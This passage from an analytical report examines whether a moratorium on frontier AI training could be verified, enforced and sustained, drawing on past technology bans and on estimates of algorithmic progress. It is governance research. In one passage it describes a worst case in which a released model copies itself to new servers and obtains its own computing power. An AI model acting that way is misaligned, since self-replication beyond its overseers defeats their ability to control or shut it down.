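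*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance but leaves open which research governments should restrict. Inspectors can't enforce a restriction until someone defines what it covers, and that is harder to do for frontier AI research than for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which officials struggled to define.

#### Inspections and responses to a breach

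A country that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 inspections a year, the same number the United States wanted in the Soviet Union around 1960. But the United States and China would both have to consent to every inspection, so either could block a search of its own territory.

That is probably the draft's worst flaw. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Even with that stronger right, no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese intelligence agencies to keep watching each other anyway, which would help, though spying alone was slow to expose the Soviet laboratories.

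If inspectors or spies found a breach, other countries would normally start with sanctions. They could then escalate to cyberattacks, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes. Parties to the agreement would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

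Iran had no nuclear weapons. Sanctions failed to stop North Korea from building them, and no country has bombed a nuclear-armed country to enforce a treaty. The threat of force might therefore restrain smaller countries, but it would be much less believable between the United States and China, which do most frontier AI development.

Some strategists would rely on threats of sabotage without a treaty. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risk of war as high under mutual sabotage and low under a coordinated halt. They warn that sabotage keeps the peace only while each side can see what the other is building. Barnett and Scher already favoured a halt when they made these ratings, but they also list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks.

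### Training resembles a reactor, and weights resemble seed

A large training run, like a nuclear reactor, needs a fixed site, scarce equipment and a great deal of power. The few companies that can afford one have other business to lose if they break a ban, and officials who find a run in progress can cut off its electricity.

The finished weights are more like seed, but they can be copied far faster. Sending a one-terabyte file of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second office connection takes a little over two hours, and the sender keeps the original. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the leading open models, and a cluster that small would escape monitoring under the draft agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using weights that developers have already published, and aim only to prevent large modifications.

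Vermeer draws another warning from encryption software, which is also easy to copy. For about two decades, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Motivated foreigners got it anyway, and American software companies lost sales. Developers also built weak versions to satisfy the rules, and in 2023 researchers were still finding security holes linked to that practice. American free-speech law made it doubtful that the government could restrict the publication of software at all, and the same problem could arise with open AI models.

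Illegal seed and copied model weights are both easier to police when people use them commercially. Monsanto could collect royalties on illegal soya because farmers had to bring their harvest to a buyer. A company that sold a banned model's services to millions of people would likewise need data centres and a way to take payment, and officials could find both. A ban could therefore keep a copied model out of ordinary commerce, but it would do little to stop a small group that wanted the model for a cyberattack. To prevent that use, a halt has to take effect before anyone trains the model.

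### Would governments agree to a halt?

Governments have given up promising technologies more often than most people suppose, according to Matthijs Maas in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped radiological weapons, which would have spread "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima never got past the design stage.

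Maas thinks people underestimate this record because they remember the weapons governments built and rarely hear about the ones they didn't build. When a state drops a technology, later observers often assume the abandoned technology would never have worked.

The point about memory is a good one, but the cases are mixed. Bureaucratic infighting and high costs ended some of the projects, and Maas says concern about risk, treaties or public opinion was the real reason in only a few. Maas also concedes that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier. Some abandoned technologies would have taken many years to build and earned nothing along the way, and some belonged to a single institution that could cancel them. Several companies are competing to develop AI, and they sell each new model as they go.

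In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) examines whether protest can overcome such pressures, and estimates that protests raised the probability of Europe's halt on GM crops by 30 to 50 percentage points and that of Germany's nuclear phase-out by 10 to 30. These are educated guesses based on a few hours' research into most of the cases, and Harrison had taken part in AI protests. The examples are more persuasive than the percentages. In 2010 Germany extended its reactors' lives, which promised energy companies about €73 billion in extra profits, but parliament cancelled the extension the next year.

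Harrison also found that the public can turn against a technology without a catastrophe. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had nothing to do with GM crops, but both helped turn Europeans against them. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 has so far led to bills but not a halt.

Commercial rivalry remains a strong objection. Germany could replace nuclear electricity, and DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs. Harrison admits that frontier models have no obvious substitute, so their developers have much less reason to accept a phase-out. Compensation might soften their opposition, as it did in Germany, and Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could pay for any chips it had to take. But under the draft, owners could keep most of their chips. Their main loss would be the future profits they expected from better models, which no government is likely to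 cover in full.

Military rivalry is harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In Gan's model, a paused leader stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead would suggest, because a follower advances partly by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. That might make a short American pause safer than it looks, but China would still be level or ahead by the end.

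*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that rivals could agree to a moratorium out of self-interest. In its model, a moratorium becomes a state's best strategy once the harm from losing control of AI is large enough compared with the other stakes. The paper takes rising public concern as a sign that this point may be closer than people think, citing a 2023 poll in which about 60 percent supported a six-month pause.

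The logic is sound, but the poll is weak evidence for it. Respondents give up nothing by supporting a pause, and the model depends on what national leaders believe. A leader who believes, like President Trump, that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" puts a very high value on winning, so the feared harm from losing control would have to be even greater for that leader to support a pause.

### Where the comparisons fail

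Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds that none is a close match:

- **Nuclear technology** also has military and civilian uses and takes great resources to develop. But governments controlled it from the start, and everyone had seen what it did to Hiroshima. Private companies lead AI development, and forecasts of an AI catastrophe are much less concrete.
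- **The internet** did well under loose, mostly private governance. Its designers saw no serious threat to human safety, so their success is a poor guide to a technology that some experts think could cause human extinction.
- **Encryption** resembles AI in being easy to copy. The security risks of letting it spread were probably smaller, though, so governments might reasonably accept higher costs to control AI.
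- **Genetic engineering** also had researchers who warned about their own work. But the biologists of the 1970s were a small community who broadly agreed on the risks, and they worked with physical materials.

Vermeer concludes that a moratorium on AI is unlikely to succeed without agreement about the danger. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause on the largest training runs, and even many signatories of its letter ignored the call. This is fair evidence about voluntary pauses but weaker evidence about a law, because companies that will not stop alone may still obey a rule that binds their competitors.

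Researchers have studied the nuclear comparison more than any other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use it and finds the same recurring objections: AI is software, it changes quickly, private companies dominate it, and there is no shared view of the risk. The popular comparison between chips and uranium also has limits, because chips emit no radiation for a detector to find and publishing a model's weights has no direct nuclear equivalent.

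Hatz still thinks the analogy is useful, partly as a source of warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

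Chinese negotiators could see Scher and colleagues' draft agreement as another Baruch Plan, because it would leave existing models in service and the United States has the best of them. But the draft would also give China an equal say with the United States over everyone else's chips, a privilege rather like the one the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the existing nuclear powers. Americans who expect their country's lead to grow would object that a freeze would prevent that.

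### Did bans hold only where few people wanted the technology?

If governments mostly ban things they can easily do without, a good record of compliance with those bans is weak evidence that a halt on AI would hold. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this argument about treaties in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), where they found that countries often comply because the treaty requires little more than they would have done anyway.

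Several of the successful bans restricted things that organizations had already stopped doing or had less need to do. San Francisco's police had stopped testing facial recognition before the city banned it, and European shops had dropped GM ingredients before ministers halted approvals. The established nuclear powers gave up nuclear testing when they had less need of it.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* tries to get around the problem by collecting cases in which people gave up large gains from a technology because of harm to others. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws on three of them: nuclear power, geoengineering, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers with a disease. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle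 of the century. That figure overstates the temptation, because most of the benefit would be climate damage avoided around the world, which whoever paid for the project could not keep. The company that trains the best AI model, by contrast, can keep much of the profit.

It is fairer to compare only bans where violators had a lot to gain. Illegal genetically modified seed took over in southern Brazil and spread widely in India, bitcoin mining returned to China, and smugglers sold AI chips there in large numbers. Only the nuclear power bans held almost completely, mainly because nuclear plants are hard to hide and few companies can build one. Both are also true of large AI training runs.

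A halt on training frontier AI would also lack an advantage of the nuclear bans, which customers barely noticed. People would keep the AI models they already had, but those would be a good substitute for new ones only as long as nobody expected better.

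## How long do technology bans last, and what would wear down an AI moratorium?

Past bans on technology have tended either to end within six years or to last for decades. The short ones often ended once officials had written rules to replace them. The long ones lasted because there was no majority to repeal them, or because a condition for ending them had not been met. A moratorium on AI would have an extra weakness. Even if every developer obeyed a fixed limit on compute, the limit would block less each year as training methods improved.

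### How past bans ended

| Measure | Years | Length | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's block on ChatGPT | 2023 | 4 weeks | OpenAI met most of the conditions |
| Gene-splicing pause | 1974–1975 | 7 months | Replacement by rules |
| Flu researchers' pause | 2012–2013 | 1 year | The researchers called it off |
| New Orleans ban on police facial recognition | 2020–2022 | 19 months | Partial repeal as murders rose |
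| Nuclear test moratorium | 1958–1961 | Under 3 years | Soviet withdrawal during the Berlin crisis |
| California's suspension of facial recognition on body cameras | 2020–2023 | 3 years | Expiry |
| First US funding pause on gain-of-function research | 2014–2017 | 3 years | Replacement by rules |
| Brazil's court orders against GM soya | 1998–2003 | 5 years | Legalisation after mass breach |
| EU halt on GM approvals | 1998–2004 | Over 5 years | Replacement by rules |
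| Moratorium on dumping radioactive waste at sea | 1983–1993 | 10 years | Replacement by a ban |
| Swiss moratorium on growing GM crops | 2005– | 21 years so far | None, after five extensions |
| Belgium's nuclear phase-out law | 2003–2025 | 22 years | Repeal after a fuel shock |
| Sweden's nuclear phase-out | 1980–2010 | 30 years | Repeal for lack of replacement power |
| Whaling moratorium | 1986– | Over 30 years | None |
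| Austria's ban on nuclear power | 1978– | 48 years so far | None |
| California's moratorium on new nuclear plants | 1976– | 50 years so far | None, with its condition unmet |

These sixteen cases are well documented but not a random sample, so their median duration of a little over five years is only a rough guide. The split between short and long bans is more informative, with nine ending within six years and the other seven lasting at least ten. Four of those seven restricted nuclear power, where governments could detect breaches and most customers did not notice the ban.

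Of the sixteen measures, only California's rule on body cameras expired, and only Brazil's collapsed because so many people broke it. A widely broken ban can also last, as China's ban on bitcoin mining has. None of the sixteen ended because research had shown the technology to be safe. In two cases, Swiss crops and whaling, the moratorium continued despite reassuring research. People who propose halting AI until scientists show it is safe are therefore counting on an outcome with little precedent.

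### Why laws outlast their majorities

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff has measured how long policies last, using more than 800 that American states have put to referendums since 1900 and that came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Luck largely decides votes that close, so the policies that barely passed and those that barely failed should be alike in other respects. Any later difference between them is then an effect of the vote. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

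A century after the vote, just under 80 percent of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had barely failed. The gap narrowed mostly in the first few decades, as supporters of rejected policies tried again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found that campaigners for land conservation also tried again after losing. Places where a referendum barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums than places where one barely passed.

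Freitas-Groff argues that policies last because people stop paying attention. A referendum draws attention to an issue for a while, and afterwards few people care enough to reopen it. There was little evidence that living with a policy made voters like it more. That counts against a theory from the economists Coate and Morris, in which a policy's beneficiaries make plans that depend on it and so become willing to pay more to keep it. Repeal is also procedurally harder than enactment. According to Econlib's *Undoing Past Policies*, legislators writing a new law can adjust its contents and trade votes until they have a majority, but a repeal leaves them much less to bargain over.

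These findings fit Austria's nuclear ban well but apply only partly to AI. Policies that attracted more public interest were somewhat less persistent, and a halt on AI would have rich opponents with a reason to raise the subject every year. Persistence also looked weaker where politicians could compromise on an amount, as they can with taxes. A compute threshold is also an amount, so Congress might never repeal it but gradually raise it until it no longer restricted anyone.

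The study also measures whether a policy is legally in force, not whether it works, by which standard China's mining ban is a success. A single state can keep its own law in force, whereas an international halt on AI could end as soon as either the United States or China withdrew.

### A date or a condition

If a moratorium has a fixed end date, its supporters need a majority to extend it. The end date also forces the issue back onto the agenda, so the moratorium loses the protection that most laws get from being ignored.

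Governments have often moved the end dates of moratoria. Swiss legislators found it easy to extend their moratorium on GM crops because it put little burden on farmers and researchers. Each renewal of an AI moratorium would put a heavy burden on developers, so they would fight it much harder. They would also know the end date in advance and could keep their chips and staff ready for it.

How long a conditional moratorium lasts depends most on who can meet its condition. The EU wrote the labelling rules its governments had demanded, and US officials wrote the policy that ended the 2014 funding pause, so both measures ended within a few years. California, by contrast, depends on the federal government and, in effect, Nevada to meet its condition. The moratorium in the Sanders-Casar bill is like the first two, because the government that imposed it would also decide how quickly to staff the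 new department.

Some AI developers are discussing conditional limits of their own. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, under which companies would commit not to pass a given level of capability until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports working on shared measures. The condition would give companies a reason to fund safety research, since they would need it to continue. But companies that judged for themselves whether they had met the condition would invite suspicion, as the flu researchers did.

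A date seems better than a technical condition for a first international agreement, because nobody yet knows how to write a condition that rivals would interpret the same way. The danger is that if negotiators miss the date, a single major power could end the limits under Finke's proposal by refusing an extension.

### What would be hard to undo

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. The reversible ones include lobbying by AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspections and their reluctance to punish breaches. A new government can take a different position on any of these, but nobody can recall a published model or make researchers forget a better training method.

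The spread of hardware falls in the middle group. Smuggled chips leave few of the sales records that investigators would use to find them. Governments may add to the problem by stockpiling chips if they expect a worldwide halt. Barnett warns that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible, which is more pessimistic than the rating of "difficult" suggests. Large hidden stocks would be easier to recover if the government holding them decided to cooperate.

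*Distributed training* would let developers use chips that a moratorium did not cover. It divides one training run among many separate clusters, each small enough to be legal, which exchange results over the internet. Both leading companies and small groups publish methods for this. One of the papers Barnett cites describes training a model with 72 billion weights among participants who did not have to trust one another. Regulators could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted cluster size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but each response would extend monitoring to more people. Barnett rates distributed training, too, as difficult to reverse.

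Better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model are both in the "almost impossible" group. Barnett counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could do great harm itself, could substantially help to develop one that could, or could be modified to do either. The worst case is a released model that can copy itself to new servers and obtain its own computing power. A RAND report considered countermeasures as extreme as shutting down the global internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere, but Barnett doubts that even those would be sure to work.

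Society's dependence on AI is difficult, though not impossible, to reverse. Companies and armies are building AI into their work, and investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. Coate and Morris's theory seems more plausible here than it did for referendums, but it works against a moratorium, because the longer governments allow rapid progress, the more people will have made plans that depend on it. Barnett notes that job losses or misuse could turn public opinion against AI.

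These ratings are the judgments of a researcher at an institute that favours a halt, and the paper does not explain the method behind them. The basic ordering is still hard to dispute. Barnett also concludes that governments should act early because nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance. That conclusion needs more support, since the same reasoning could justify early action against any poorly understood technology. It is more persuasive for the cheap measures Barnett recommends, such as keeping track of chips, than for an immediate halt.

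### How quickly a compute threshold loses its effect

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a model that takes *C* operations to train today will take *C* / *r*^*t* after *t* years. The table applies this to a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today. The third column shows when the same capability would fit under the 10^24 limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. The last column shows how long 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, would take to do the training run in the second column.

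| Annual reduction | Operations needed after 3 years | Time until 10^24 is enough | Training time on 16 H100s, using the methods of year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 2.4 × 10^25 | 9.8 years | 49 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.2 years | 7 years |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | 2 years | 73 days |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1.1 years | 8 hours |

A fixed threshold would hold for about four years at the threefold rate, but would fail soon after it was signed at the sixtyfold rate. Within three years at the faster rate, somebody could train the model overnight on unmonitored hardware.

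All four rates come from published research, and the differences between them show how poorly anyone understands this question. The threefold figure describes models from 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft agreement, covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, Scher drew a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The weighted average of the slopes was 60-fold a year, but the median was 16-fold. Scher forecast a rate of about 20-fold for the following year, with a range from 2 to 200.

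Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the rate at about tenfold, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest estimate, about 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and model size stay the same.

The highest rate may overstate the danger to a moratorium for two reasons. First, much of the gain comes from better training data, some of which larger models produce. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, which is called *distillation*. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance for about 3 percent of the training compute. During a halt, people could use distillation to match existing models with little compute. But they could not distil a stronger model that nobody had trained, so progress beyond the old frontier would probably be slower than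 the catch-up that Scher's figures describe.

The other reason is that many improvements work best in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.5-fold a year. At small scales, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, or at most 1.5-fold a year. In one comparison that Epoch AI reproduces, the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design in a run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. Someone training in secret on a few chips would therefore benefit less from new methods than a large company does. But these experiments used far less compute than any frontier model, so the size of the effect at 10^24 operations is a guess.

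### Lower thresholds, research limits and other measures

To keep blocking the same capability, regulators have to lower the compute threshold as fast as the compute needed to reach that capability falls. At the tenfold annual rate, the limit of 10^24 operations would have to drop to 10^22 after two years. Because 16 H100s can perform that many operations in about a week, regulators would then have to monitor smaller clusters as well. To stop permitted clusters from training more capable models, they would have to cut the limit from 16 chips to one within about two and a half years at the threefold rate, or 14 months at the tenfold rate. Barnett thinks this form of control would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

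Limits on research would slow the rate of progress. If they cut it from tenfold to 1.6-fold a year, the 10^24 threshold would block today's 10^26 models for almost ten years instead of two. Setting the threshold ten times lower at the start would add only one year at the tenfold rate. Research limits would therefore do more than a stricter initial threshold to make a moratorium last, but they are also the part that governments would find hardest to define and police. Barnett expects that a halt would not work for more than a few months without some limits on research.

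Pachocki's proposal would set a limit on *pretraining loss* instead of compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss generally means a more capable model. A developer with better algorithms would reach the loss limit sooner and have to stop, whereas a compute threshold would let it continue. But inspectors can estimate compute from chips and electricity, while they would need access to the developer's systems to measure loss.

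Kaplan points out that loss also doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much this matters by comparing open models with the same loss. Their scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a range from 35 to 75 percent. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The companies might improve their models faster than that if a cap left them no other way to improve.

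### When AI does the research

All of these rates assume that people do most of the research, which is becoming less true. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The evaluators spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing employees, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI.

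The twofold figure is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the evaluators analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if they include other companies' models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", roughly twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. The company has told investors it may reach this threshold soon. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

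If efficiency gains also came twice as fast, a threefold annual improvement would become ninefold, and the 10^24 threshold would last about two years instead of four. Halting training and limiting human researchers might not prevent this speedup, since permitted models could keep doing research. How much those models could do would depend on when the halt began. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of software tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. A moratorium that started a year later would therefore leave much better research assistants in use.

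### Would progress catch up after a pause?

Critics argue that a pause only stores up progress, because chip production and research continue and developers can use the results all at once when it ends. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for training to a third each year and that the stock of chips triples each year. After a two-year pause on training alone, developers would have 9 times as many chips and could get 9 times as much out of each one, an 81-fold increase in effective compute. Without a pause, they would have reached the same point in several steps, with a chance to notice problems at each one.

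OpenAI's recent history may be a real example. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that its models' loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A forum commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests the ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused compute in a few months.

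That account fits the timing but may not explain the whole acceleration. At the new rate, nine months bring as much improvement as five years did at the old rate, far more than a two-year backlog would explain. However, the old rate includes the two slow years, so OpenAI's normal pace could have been considerably faster. Help from AI is another possible cause. OpenAI was also free to run experiments throughout, which it would not be under a moratorium that restricted research.

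Supporters of a halt can reply that the size of the jump depends on what the halt covers. If it also stopped the production of new AI chips and held improvements in methods to 1.6-fold a year, the jump after two years would be about 2.6-fold instead of 81-fold. Scher and colleagues' draft would let chip production continue under inspection, so the stock of hardware would still grow.

Ideas may also accumulate more slowly than the objection assumes. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest algorithmic advances of the past took a lot of compute to develop and test. A researcher limited to small runs might discard a method that would have been valuable in a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this slows progress only slightly, given how AI companies probably measure their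 gains. But Davidson is asking whether AI could improve itself rapidly without more compute. The slowdown would probably be greater if a law cut the largest permitted run to a hundredth of its former size.

Neither reply removes the problem entirely, because some unused ideas and chips would accumulate during any pause. Governments could phase them in by raising the limit in steps, with a period of testing after each. This would allow time to notice problems, which a sudden restart would not. But regulators would have to stay in place after the moratorium officially ended, when developers would be most impatient to see them go.
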